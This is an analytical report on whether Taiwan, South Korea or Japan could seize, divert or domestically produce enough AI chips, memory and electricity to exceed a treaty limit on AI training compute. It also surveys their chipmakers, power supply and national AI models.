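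Training a large model also requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Copper cables carry the data within a Blackwell or Rubin rack. Between racks, it travels through network switches and optical modules, and Chinese companies make many of the modules. A government could take some of these parts from servers bound for export, but probably not in the right proportions.

Software is a smaller obstacle for Nvidia's chips. Anyone can download the drivers and programming tools, and copies already in Taiwan would keep working. Nvidia said in 2025 that its GPUs contain no kill switch. But the chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so chips seized before final testing might be unusable if a key or file were missing. Taiwanese test companies and server makers already set up these chips, so they presumably have most of what they need.

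The largest obstacle is finding a site with enough power. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in Indiana had about 700,000 H100-equivalents when Epoch AI listed it as the largest known, with 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. Newer chips need less power, roughly 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, but even the low total for seized chips would require about 3.5 gigawatts. That is far more than Taiwan's data centres could spare, so most of the chips would sit in warehouses.

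This matters less because a breakout might need very few of these chips. The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents that could do 10²⁶ operations in 29 days amounts to 40,000 B300s, or about 560 racks. Taiwan's factories produce that many chips in one or two days. The chips would need about 110 megawatts, which is as much power as a large factory uses. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got 100,000 H100s running in Memphis in about four months, using an empty factory and gas turbines on trailers. Taiwan could perhaps do something similar, and it would spend nearly all of that time preparing the building and power supply.

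Matching the present frontier would take more computation. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's model of July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the computation used in the largest training runs has kept growing four- to fivefold a year, it is now near 4 × 10²⁷ operations. A million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation would need nearly four months and 1.1 gigawatts for a run of that size. The low total covers this number of chips three times over. For either goal, then, a seizure would almost eliminate Taiwan's wait for chips but would not shorten the other waits.

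### A hidden diversion

A government that wanted to avoid detection could instead divert a small share of production. One per cent of a quarter's output is at least 60,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, these would take about twelve hours to exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues.

Customers would notice missing chips, so someone would have to explain the loss. False reports of packaging failures could account for both the logic dies and the eight stacks of memory that each stolen GPU needs. Underreporting the yield of logic dies wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't explain the missing memory, which Nvidia has bought and counted. One extra packaging failure in a hundred might look like ordinary variation. The plan would still need engineers at TSMC, a test company and a server maker to keep quiet, and inspectors could expose it by asking to see the scrapped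 parts.

A state could more simply buy chips through front companies after they leave the factory, as smugglers have done for Chinese buyers. Epoch AI had to rely largely on indictments and press reports to estimate how many chips smugglers diverted to China, which suggests that outsiders often learn of such losses late. An AI agreement that counted chips only at data centres would be vulnerable to both methods. One that also tracked each die, memory stack and failed package inside the factory would be much harder to cheat.

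### Stock and flow

The factories' continuing output is far more valuable over time than the chips in Taiwan on the day of a seizure, which the government can take only once. At present rates, a year's output is 24 to 34 million H100-equivalents, several times what the government could seize that day.

Taiwan would need foreign suppliers to keep producing complete AI chips. TSMC has the photomasks, the patterned plates from which lithography machines print a design, so it could physically go on printing Nvidia's dies without Nvidia's consent. But it couldn't make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the chips also need. If South Korean and American suppliers stopped deliveries, production of complete chips would continue only until the HBM in Taiwan ran out.

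Nvidia's stock of HBM in July may have been enough for four to ten weeks of its GPU production. This estimate supposes that 30% to 50% of Nvidia's unfinished inventory was raw materials. It also uses Epoch AI's assumptions that about three-quarters of those materials were for GPUs and that HBM made up about half of the GPU materials by value. If memory makes up 63% of a chip's production cost, as it did in late 2025, Nvidia had enough for another 500,000 to 1.2 million GPUs. The estimate is generous because it assumes that all the memory was in Taiwan. After the memory ran out, TSMC would be making logic dies with no memory to attach to them. The dies could be stored and used if the government later found memory, but they would not contribute to a quick breakout.

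The fabs would last longer. They have stocks of photoresist and spare parts, and their lithography machines can run for a while without ASML's engineers. Their output would probably decline over months as machines failed and chemicals ran short. By then, the memory shortage would already have stopped AI chip production.

A host state may gain little by controlling one part of a supply chain, as a Dutch case shows. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but packaged most of its chips in China. China blocked exports of the packaged chips within days, carmakers ran short, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Taiwan has more of the chain than the Dutch did, but the parts it lacks matter just as much.

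A state would also have a financial reason not to seize the chips. At $50,000 a GPU, the chips with memory in the table would be worth about $65 billion to $195 billion once finished. Taiwan's central government spends roughly $100 billion a year, so fair compensation could cost it most of a year's budget or more. Shilov reports that Nvidia's supply commitments had reached $390 billion by November 2026. Not all of that would go to Taiwan, but it covers only one customer. A government that seized the stock would risk losing future business worth several times as much, in addition to facing any retaliation.

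A government might accept those consequences if it thought its survival depended on one model, or if it expected to lose the factories anyway. In ordinary conditions, keeping the chips looks like a terrible trade, which is some evidence that Taiwan wouldn't attempt it. But the chips would be just as available to a government that no longer cared about the consequences.

### South Korea and Japan

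South Korea could seize a comparable amount of AI hardware, measured by how many chips its memory could supply, but it couldn't train a model with that memory without logic dies and packaging from Taiwan. If SK hynix and Samsung make nearly all of their 83% share of HBM at home, the half-year of output in progress there at any moment is enough for roughly 10 to 14 million H100-equivalents, though most of it is unfinished.

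The stock would be useful mainly in a trade. Two governments could complete chips together if one had only dies and the other had only memory, and Taiwan and South Korea together cover most of the production steps. But they would have to break the same agreement at the same time, and each depends on the United States for its defence, so a joint diversion seems much less likely than either state acting alone.

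Japan is even further from having AI chips it could seize. It supplies foreign chip companies with wafers, photoresist, build-up film, coater-developers and test machines. Seizing a month's exports would give the government chemicals, some of which spoil within months, and machines that are useful only in a fab that has all the others. Micron makes some memory in Japan, but it has the same limits as South Korea's.

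For South Korea and Japan, the foreign-owned chips worth seizing are those already running in American cloud companies' data centres on their soil. They already have servers, networks and power, so seizing them would avoid almost all the steps that make diversion slow. But these chips are installed compute rather than factory output, and any country that hosts a large data centre could do the same, even if it makes no chips.

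## Whether any of the three could make a complete AI chip alone

If Taiwan seized foreign customers' chips and its suppliers retaliated, production would stop within months for lack of memory. A state that made every major part itself wouldn't have this weakness. A state can make a chip "alone" if the chip designers, logic fab, HBM plant and packaging line are all on its own territory, even if it imports machines, materials and design software, as every advanced chipmaker does.

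By that standard, South Korea already makes a complete AI chip, but only in small numbers, and the chip is for running finished models rather than training new ones. Taiwan could probably make one by taking over American-owned memory plants. Japan has no advanced logic process in production and is unlikely to make a complete chip before 2029.

### South Korea

Samsung is the only company that runs an advanced foundry, makes HBM and packages logic chips and HBM together. It can also afford to expand. Thanks to demand for memory, its chip business made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won (about $80 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026).

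Samsung's foundry is the weak part. Nvidia and Qualcomm both moved major products from Samsung to TSMC earlier this decade, and many blamed Samsung's low yields. Samsung started making 2-nanometre chips in 2025, the same year as TSMC. In *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, Nam (2026) describes the current yield of above 60% as a market assumption, not a company figure. In *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, published in October, Liang (2026) thought that Samsung still had to achieve competitive yields and stable output at its new fab in Texas.

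A yield of 60% also means little unless one knows the size of the die. If defects fall on a wafer at random, then

Yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit area)

If the 60% refers to a phone chip of one square centimetre, the same process would yield about 20% on a die of 3.2 square centimetres and under 2% on one of 8, roughly the size of a Rubin die. Real AI chips have higher yields because designers include spare cores and switch off the faulty ones. Nvidia, for example, sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 core clusters working. Even so, a process good enough for phone chips may be far from adequate for large AI chips.

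Samsung's best-known 2-nanometre customer is Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion deal for chips from the Texas fab. Production there began ahead of schedule, according to *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026). A review of Rapidus's competitors by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI, 2026) cites industry estimates of 20,000 wafers a month for the fab, possibly rising to more than 50,000 if enough customers sign up. South Korea's government couldn't seize any of this output, because the fab is in Texas. But a prototype of Tesla's AI5 chip carried a mark indicating that it was made in South Korea in the 13th week of 2026, so Samsung can evidently make such chips there too.

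A breakout wouldn't need 2-nanometre chips. The H100 comes from TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, and Samsung has made chips of that generation for years. Rebellions, a South Korean start-up, uses Samsung's 4-nanometre process for its largest chip, the Rebel100 (originally called REBEL-Quad). Samsung makes the four logic dies, supplies four stacks of its own HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, and packages the dies and memory together. Some circuit designs are licensed from abroad, but all the main production steps take place in South Korea. The chip's peak 16-bit speed is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or one H100-equivalent.

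There is no reliable public count of Rebel100s in use, but the number Samsung could make is easier to estimate. Each die measures about 320 square millimetres, so a wafer holds about 180. If 60% worked, one wafer would supply 27 chips, and the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 3,700 wafers, which a line running 5,000 wafers a month would start in three weeks. If only 20% worked, the fleet would take about 11,000 wafers, which the same line would start in a little over two months. The fleet would also need 400,000 stacks of HBM, about as many as 50,000 Rubin GPUs use.

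Packaging could slow this down, because Samsung packages far fewer large AI chips than TSMC. A chip normally spends five to six months in production, so with packaging delays South Korea could perhaps have 100,000 of these chips within eight or nine months of ordering the wafers. It could order the wafers before any breakout, since chips for running models have an ordinary commercial use.

FuriosaAI, the other well-known South Korean designer, depends on Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the logic die of its RNGD chip on a 5-nanometre process and packages it with HBM from SK hynix. FuriosaAI received a first production batch of 4,000 cards in January 2026 and planned to make about 20,000 over the year. Each card has about a quarter of the computing power of an H100, so the first batch came to roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 20 minutes of output from Taiwan's factories.

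Even this small batch would matter under a low enough limit. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100-equivalents would take about four weeks to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues. But FuriosaAI designed the card to run models, and nobody has shown that it can train a large one at near that utilisation.

### Japan

Japan's main gap is in making advanced logic chips. The government's answer is Rapidus, a company that Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and five other Japanese firms founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Chitose, Hokkaido. Rapidus licensed its process from IBM and sent more than 150 engineers to New York to learn it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026).

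On 3 December 2026 Rapidus postponed mass production of chips for AI data centres. It had planned to start making them together with standard chips for uses such as cars and robots. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026), citing Nikkei, reports that the company now intends to make only the standard chips at first. Rapidus attributes the delay to customers' rising demands, which have slowed work on the more complex process design kit, the set of rules and circuit models that customers need to design chips for a particular fab.

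Technical trouble is probably also to blame. Rapidus needed stable production of SRAM, the small, fast memory built into every logic die, by the summer of 2026. According to people familiar with the matter cited in 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), it still had no working SRAM in November and was at least several months behind. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors that must match closely, and an advanced die contains hundreds of millions of cells. If one cell in a million failed, a die with 500 million cells would have 500 bad ones. In *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, Shilov (2026) likewise considers getting from working transistors to working memory cells much harder than making the transistors.

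| Date | Step at Rapidus |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Construction starts |
| December 2024 | ASML delivers the first EUV machine |
| April 2025 | First EUV exposure; pilot line opens |
| July 2025 | First working 2-nanometre transistors |
| December 2025 | Early design kit for customers to evaluate |
| Summer 2026 | Deadline for working SRAM, which Rapidus missed |
| Early 2027 | Standard design kit |
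| October 2027 to March 2028 | First standard chips, from about 6,000 wafers a month |
| Around 2028 | High-performance design kit |
| April 2028 to March 2029, or later | Mass production of AI data-centre chips |

Even the last date looks optimistic. Customers can't finish a design until the kit is complete, and they must then make and test samples before mass production. If the high-performance kit arrives during 2028, mass production of AI chips seems more likely in 2029 or 2030. Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, said in February that managers and staff still saw themselves as at the first of the ten stations on the climb.

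The Japanese government had put ¥2.6 trillion into Rapidus by June, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026), and METI plans to add about ¥300 billion in fiscal 2027. Reaching stable 2-nanometre production should cost roughly ¥5 trillion, or about $32 billion. That is less than half of what Samsung's chip business earned in that quarter. METI wants Rapidus to raise about ¥1 trillion in private equity and at least ¥2 trillion in loans, with government guarantees for some of the borrowing. Private investors contributed ¥167.6 billion in the February round. More than 60 companies were in talks about using the fab, but none had signed a volume order by July.

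Japan's government could command Rapidus more easily than Taiwan's could command TSMC. A state agency owns Rapidus's buildings and equipment, and the economy ministry holds a golden share that lets it veto major decisions. The state normally has only 11.5% of the votes, but it can convert other shares into a controlling stake if the company gets into serious trouble. The listed reasons for conversion don't include breaching an AI agreement, but that might not long delay a government willing to break a treaty.

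TSMC's plants at Kumamoto, in southern Japan, are a less risky source of logic dies. The first has been in mass production since December 2024, but only on processes of 12 to 28 nanometres, which are too old for a competitive AI chip. TSMC began building the second in 2025 and has since upgraded the planned process to 4 nanometres and then to 3, the generation used for Rubin. Production is due around 2028, and these would be the first dies of that class made in Japan. TSMC would still control the process and could send the wafers to Taiwan for packaging.

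For memory, Japan has Micron's plant in Hiroshima, which makes DRAM on the company's most advanced processes. Much of the stacking that turns Micron's DRAM into HBM takes place in Taiwan, so the plant doesn't yet give Japan a complete HBM supply. Micron plans to spend about ¥1.5 trillion on a new HBM building in Hiroshima, with shipments around 2028. Saimemory, a SoftBank subsidiary, is working with Intel on a Japanese alternative, a new kind of stacked memory that it aims to sell in fiscal 2029.

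Packaging seems to be going better than the rest of Rapidus's plan. A prototype line was fully running by April 2026, according to TrendForce (2026), and the official plan is to start mass-producing advanced packages around fiscal 2028.

Japan does have a chip designer with experience of AI training, the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks. It has designed MN-Core processors since the late 2010s and used them in its own supercomputers, with TSMC making the chips. The first MN-Core cluster contained fewer than 200 boards, and there is no good public count for the current version, MN-Core 2. The company's next chip, the L1000, is for running models and is due in 2027. The company chose Samsung in 2024 to make a future 2-nanometre chip, then signed a preliminary agreement with Rapidus in January 2025. Until Rapidus can make AI chips, Preferred Networks has to rely on a foreign foundry.

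### Taiwan

Taiwan has the best logic and packaging lines in the world, and thousands of people who can turn a circuit design into the detailed layout that a fab prints. Alchip has done this work for Amazon's Trainium, MediaTek helps Google with its TPUs, and Global Unichip, in which TSMC owns a large stake, worked on FuriosaAI's RNGD. But foreign customers design the architecture of those chips and write most of their software, and no Taiwanese company sells a large training chip of its own.

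Designing an AI chip would probably take two to three years, but Taiwan wouldn't need to do this in a breakout because TSMC could keep making Nvidia's dies. The remaining obstacle would be high-bandwidth memory (HBM), since Taiwanese companies such as Nanya and Winbond make ordinary DRAM but don't make HBM in volume.

Micron, however, makes DRAM at Taichung and Taoyuan and assembles HBM at Taichung. In January 2026 it agreed to buy a fab at Tongluo from the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC, and it expects to produce DRAM there from the second half of 2027. The HBM that Taiwan would run out of after a seizure is therefore partly made in plants that its own police could take over.

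These plants could supply a useful amount of HBM. Micron has half a year's HBM in production, which is enough for 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents, calculated the same way as for South Korea's memory. If Taiwan could finish only a tenth of that by itself, it would still have memory for at least 200,000 H100-equivalents every six months.

The estimate assumes the plants would keep running after Micron lost control of them. Most of the staff are Taiwanese and know the process, but some of the DRAM dies come from Japan, and Micron could cut off software and engineering support from the United States. Output would probably fall quickly and then partly recover. The remaining output might be enough for a fleet of 100,000 chips, but it wouldn't keep TSMC's packaging lines busy.

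### Why a new process takes years

Engineers at a new fab have to wait for its machines before they can start learning to use them. Rapidus received its first EUV machine 15 months after construction began and did not expose a wafer until April 2025. Lithography is only a small part of the line. More than 200 machines have to start working together, according to DIGITIMES, and a fault in any of them can ruin wafers that the others have processed correctly.

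The next step is yield learning, in which engineers run wafers, find the defects, change the process and run more. A wafer normally spends about three months in an advanced fab, so a team can complete only about four full rounds a year if each builds on the last. At that rate, Rapidus had time for five rounds between opening its pilot line and the summer deadline for SRAM. Engineers speed this up by testing several variations at once and by running only the steps they suspect of causing defects. Rapidus also processes wafers one at a time instead of in batches, which it says gives faster results and more data. It has not published a yield figure, and Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025) noted that Koike wouldn't say how many working chips the first wafers had produced.

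More money can't shorten this time much. Rapidus had IBM's process, generous government funding and more than 1,000 employees by the end of 2025, yet it will need at least four and a half years from starting construction to making AI chips. TSMC and Samsung can start a new process sooner because they have experienced teams and older production lines already running.

But a government in a hurry could use a process long before a company could sell its output at a profit. If Rapidus ran 6,000 wafers a month, each with 60 large dies, and only 10% of the dies worked, it would still get 36,000 good dies a month. If each had half the 16-bit speed of a two-die Rubin GPU, a month's output would equal about 70,000 H100-equivalents. Each chip would be very expensive, but six weeks of production would be enough for the hypothetical fleet. A working process with very poor yields is therefore enough for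 a breakout, though Rapidus won't have even that until its SRAM works.

### How the domestic chips compare with Nvidia's

The table compares peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin's lead over the H100 is larger, about nine to one, so a team that can train at lower precision would gain more from Rubin than the table shows.

| Chip | Who makes the logic die | Main use | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents |
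|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellions Rebel100 | Samsung, South Korea | Running models | about 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Preferred Networks MN-Core 2 | TSMC, Taiwan | Training and scientific computing | about 0.4 | 250,000 |
| FuriosaAI RNGD | TSMC, Taiwan | Running models | about 0.26 | 390,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | TSMC, Taiwan | Both | about 2.5 | 40,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC, Taiwan | Both | about 4 | 25,000 |

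The Rebel100 is a quarter as fast as Rubin on paper, and its disadvantage is bigger in practice. South Korea could make up the difference in rated speed by using four times as many chips, but they would need more cables and switches and would spend more time waiting for one another's results. Nvidia connects 72 Rubin GPUs in a rack so that they work almost as one machine. The South Korean cards have no comparable link, although their designers could add one in a later generation.

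Training a model also needs more complex software than running one. Running a model means calculating its answers. Training also means working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, storing many intermediate results, and keeping thousands of chips in step for weeks while some of them fail. Nvidia's CUDA software and its libraries handle most of this, and Nvidia and its users have been correcting them for nearly two decades. A new chip needs its own compiler, fast versions of the common calculations, and software for communication between chips.

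Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs instead of Nvidia chips, but it has worked on TPUs for more than ten years. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, ran into repeated failures even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia for training. Other Chinese developers have since trained models on Ascend, so the problems can be solved. A South Korean team that needed to train only one known type of model could also do without most of CUDA's features. AI coding agents should make the work faster than it was for Google or Huawei. One to two years seems a reasonable guess for a reliable system of 100,000 chips. A small run at poor utilisation might be possible in a few months.

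### What could change by the end of 2028

South Korea has the best chance of closing its remaining gap within two years. It already has the factories, and Rebellions or Samsung could adapt an existing design for training while a software team worked on the rest. South Korea is very unlikely to match Nvidia's performance per chip in that time. Its chip would probably be worse than Nvidia's 2026 chips and much worse than those of 2028, but it could still be used to train a model beyond a low fixed limit.

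Whether Taiwan could make a complete AI chip alone depends on who controls Micron's plants in Taiwan. Taking them over could give it some HBM almost immediately. A Taiwanese-owned HBM industry is very unlikely by 2028, because it would need new factories and a process that no local company has mastered. A Taiwanese training chip is possible by then if somebody pays for one, but it would add little to a breakout as long as TSMC could keep making Nvidia's chips.

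The parts of an AI chip will probably be made in Japan before a complete chip is. If both companies keep to their schedules, TSMC will be making 3-nanometre dies in Kumamoto and Micron will be shipping HBM from Hiroshima around 2028, but the packaging step will still be missing. An AI chip with Rapidus logic will probably come later and would still need Micron's memory.

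## Taiwan's domestic computing, electricity and AI models

Taiwan's factories produce between 460,000 and 650,000 H100-equivalents a week, and nearly all of them go abroad. The known AI clusters running in Taiwan, excluding those of American cloud companies, total roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about three hours of output. Even if GMI Cloud and Foxconn have finished everything they announced, the total would be about 50,000, still less than a day's output.

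Taiwan has no special claim to the chips it makes, and Taiwanese buyers order from Nvidia like buyers elsewhere. Taiwan also has no company like Amazon or Google to place large orders. TSMC promises not to compete with its customers, so it doesn't sell AI computing, and server makers such as Quanta and Wistron make their money by filling American orders. The other possible buyers are the government, which has spent little on computing, and a few private companies, which struggle to get electricity.

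### The clusters

The government's main AI machine is Nano 4, run by the National Center for High-performance Computing (NCHC) in a Tainan science park. NCHC's *HPC and AI* lists 1,760 H200s, which are as fast as H100s but have more memory, and 144 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs. Their combined peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 2,100 H100-equivalents. The machine opened on 1 June 2026 with a month of free trials, according to NCHC (2026). NCHC's director, Chang Chau-lyan, told the Taipei Times (2026) that academic researchers, the government and companies would each get a third of the machine's time.

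| Cluster | Owner | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Power | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwania 2 | NCHC | 2,016 V100s | about 250 | about 0.8 MW | 2018 |
| Taipei-1, in Kaohsiung | Nvidia | 512 H100s | about 500 | Unpublished | 2023 |
| Ubilink | Ubilink, a Taiwanese cloud company | 1,024 H100s | about 1,000 | Unpublished | 2024 |
| Nano 5 | NCHC | about 280 H100-class chips, inferred from peak speed | about 280 | Unpublished | 2025 |
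| Nano 4 | NCHC | 1,760 H200s, 144 Blackwells | 2,100 | 2.2 MW for the H200s | June 2026 |
| Visionbay.ai, in Kaohsiung | Foxconn | 1,800–2,500 B300s, inferred from power | 4,500–6,300 | 5 MW | July 2026 |
| GMI Cloud | GMI Cloud, an American company | about 7,000 Blackwells planned | about 17,500 | 16 MW | Planned for March 2026 |
| Foxconn and Nvidia project, in Kaohsiung | Foxconn | 4,608 Blackwells planned at first, later 10,000 | 11,500–25,000 | Up to 100 MW | In stages |

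Plans for the Kaohsiung project in the last row have grown faster than the project itself. TweakTown's *NVIDIA, Foxconn to build Taiwan's fastest supercomputer* describes the original 2024 plan for 64 racks with 72 GPUs each. In May 2025 the two companies raised the number to 10,000 GPUs, and Foxconn talked of building up to 100 megawatts in stages. The cluster that its subsidiary Visionbay.ai opened in July 2026 draws 5 megawatts. Customers had already taken more than 90% of its capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai subsidiary begins commercial operations of 5MW AI cluster* (2026), so a lack of demand doesn't explain its size. SETN's *鴻海亞灣超算啟用 全台最大輝達HGX B300 AI集群營運* reports that Visionbay.ai intends to add more Blackwell chips, then Rubin chips.

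Supercomputer rankings are a poor guide to Taiwan's AI computing capacity. Taiwan had 11 systems on the June 2026 TOP500 list, totaling 213 petaflops (1 petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second), according to CNA's *全球超級電腦榜單 台灣11套系統上榜總算力破213PF* (2026). But the list measures speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI does not. Blackwell chips provide 17% of Nano 4's speed for AI but only 5% of its 64-bit speed. The B300 has hardly any 64-bit speed, so an inspector who relied on the list could miss Foxconn's cluster, which is probably more than twice as powerful as Nano 4 for training.

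Although Nano 4 is small, the government could use it to exceed a low compute limit just by cancelling other users' time. At 40% utilisation, it would take two weeks to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take nearly four years.

Chang says Taiwan is slightly behind in advanced computing because of a limited budget, but the country could afford more. At $50,000 a GPU, the 40,000 B300s in the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost $2 billion, excluding buildings and networks. That is about 2% of the central government's annual spending. Successive governments have preferred to spend the money on other things, which is reasonable if they can rent computing from American companies. The small number of chips in Taiwan today is therefore weak evidence of how many the country could buy if computing were a higher priority.

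### Finding the electricity

Money would not solve the power problem as quickly. Taiwan shut its last nuclear reactor, a unit of about 950 megawatts at Maanshan in the far south, in May 2025. In a referendum that August, about 74% of voters supported restarting the plant, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Taipower, the state-run electricity company, has since been preparing for a restart. It expected the safety inspections to take 18 months to two years, so the reactor is unlikely to supply power before 2028.

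New gas plants have more than replaced the lost capacity, though nearly all the gas comes by sea. Demand peaks at around 41 gigawatts on hot afternoons, when solar panels help meet it. Supply is tighter after sunset, when demand is still high and the panels produce nothing. The government aims to keep at least 7% in reserve then, or roughly 2.5 gigawatts. The hypothetical fleet would use about 110 megawatts, or 4% of that reserve. But running even the low estimate of chips the state could seize would take 3.5 gigawatts, which is more than the whole reserve.

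Chip factories compete for the same electricity. TSMC uses about 9% of Taiwan's power, an average of some 3 gigawatts, and S&P Global Ratings projected in 2024 that its share could approach a quarter by 2030. DIGITIMES's *台電三階段布局應對AI算力潮* calls AI and chipmaking "electricity-eating monsters" that Taipower has to feed together. If the government had to choose between them, it would have a good commercial reason to favour the fabs. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was about $120 billion, or $40 million for each megawatt it used. A megawatt of AI chips rented out at $2 an hour per H100-equivalent brings in about $16 million a year. (These are revenues rather than profits, and the comparison is rough.)

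The third difficulty is location. Northern Taiwan uses more power than it generates, so Taipower has to bring the rest up from the centre and south. In 2024 it stopped approving data centres larger than 5 megawatts in Taoyuan and everywhere north of it. Taipower wants large AI data centres to move near the power stations and send their results north by fibre, according to Liu (2026), in *Taipower pushes 'information flow' strategy to ease northern Taiwan's AI data center*. Important customers still want to be in Taipei. Liu (2026), in *Nvidia's Taipei hub pushes power demand to 240MW*, reports that Nvidia's planned headquarters there has helped push expected demand to 240 megawatts. The limits on northern sites are a nuisance for companies that want to be near their users, but they would hardly affect a breakout, because a training run doesn't serve users and could just as well take place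 in Tainan or Kaohsiung.

A 100-megawatt data centre needs its own high-voltage supply because an ordinary local line can't carry that much power. Taipower has to plan a route, get the land or dig under the streets, lay the cable and connect it to a substation with large transformers. According to *AI data center boom in Taiwan faces power, high-voltage line hurdles* (Liu, 2026), a dedicated 161-kilovolt line takes about two years. If training then took one month, a state that waited for the line would need about 25 months to break out, however fast it got the chips.

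To move quickly, the government would look for a site that already had a power connection. TSMC's fabs have high-voltage lines, cooling water and backup power, and a fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 110 megawatts, less than 4% of what the company uses. If foreign suppliers had cut off memory, the obvious source of that electricity would be the production lines for AI chips. Steelworks and chemical plants also have suitable connections. Converting any of these sites would still take months, because the chips need their own pumps, pipes and power distribution. Two years is therefore probably too pessimistic for a fleet of this size. A million H100-equivalents would need about 1.1 gigawatts, so the state would have to take more than a third of TSMC's power or wait for new lines.

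### What 100 megawatts could run

The H200 section of Nano 4 drew 2.214 megawatts during the TOP500 test, according to NCHC's *Supercomputer “晶創26” First Showcased in SC25 and Ranked 29th on the TOP500* (2025). That is 1.26 kilowatts for each of its 1,760 GPUs, including a share of the ordinary processors and the network. NCHC gives the machine's power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computers use, as 1.18, so cooling and other losses raise the figure to about 1.5 kilowatts. At that rate, 100 megawatts could run about 67,000 H200s.

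For newer chips, the calculation below assumes that a rack of 72 B300s draws about 140 kilowatts and a rack of 72 Rubins about 200, with the same allowance for cooling. Training times assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

| Chip | Kilowatts per chip, with cooling | Chips on 100 MW | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 4 × 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.5 | 67,000 | 67,000 | 43 days | 4.7 years |
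| B300 | 2.3 | 44,000 | 110,000 | 26 days | 2.9 years |
| Rubin | 3.3 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 24 days | 2.6 years |

The last column is roughly the size of today's largest training runs. A 100-megawatt site is easily large enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations but far too small to match the frontier. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would shorten the times, especially for Rubin, but not enough to change that conclusion.

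Taiwan could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run without a new site. NCHC's computing centre in Tainan has a capacity of 15 megawatts. If the government replaced the machines there with about 63 racks of Rubin GPUs, it would have about 18,000 H100-equivalents and could finish the run in a little over five months. It would first need to refit the cooling and get the racks, which Taiwan is well placed to do. A 110-megawatt site that took six months to prepare would finish only slightly later, after about seven months including preparation, and could then start larger runs.

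### The models and their makers

Taiwan's best-known public model is TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine. The National Science and Technology Council, the government's research funding body, started it in 2023, partly so that officials and companies would have a chatbot that didn't repeat Beijing's views or use mainland Chinese wording. Its initial budget was about NT$230 million ($7.4 million), enough to buy 150 GPUs at today's prices.

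The TAIDE team doesn't train its models from nothing. It takes an open-weight model, at first Meta's Llama and more recently Google's Gemma, continues training it on text in traditional Chinese, and then teaches it to follow instructions. The version built on Llama 3 in 2024 has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 43 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of added text. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

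Operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

which gives 2 × 10²¹ for TAIDE's added training. That is a fifth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval, and a five-hundredth of their ceiling. The model card gives the training time as 2,336 hours on one H100, which Nano 4's H200s could do in about 80 minutes.

The TAIDE team says an early version of its model came close to GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, at office tasks such as writing letters, summarising and translating. This was a decent result for the money, but it is little evidence of ability in reasoning or programming, where frontier models have improved most. TAIDE now runs on Taiwan AI RAP, a national platform that also offers the unmodified Gemma and Llama. Quantum Computing Report lists TAIDE and the platform among the projects that NCHC's new machine is meant to support.

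Private teams have also built on foreign models. MediaTek's research arm based its Breeze models on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Foxconn built FoxBrain, announced in March 2025, by training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 further on 120 H100s for about four weeks. At 40% utilisation, this took around 10²³ operations. Meta had already used about 6 × 10²⁴, some sixty times as many, to train the original model. Foxconn's training run is the largest of these efforts for which the company published enough to make an estimate, and it used about a tenth of the computation allowed under the draft treaty's ceiling.

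Adapting a model is easier than training one from scratch. A team starting from scratch has to collect and clean trillions of tokens, run hundreds of small experiments to choose the settings, and fix the main training run when it becomes unstable. Modern models also need a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which they practise on problems and are rewarded for successful attempts. No Taiwanese team has publicly done all this on a large scale. A breakout team could skip much of it by starting with the strongest open-weight model available, and the experience of the TAIDE and FoxBrain teams would then be directly useful.

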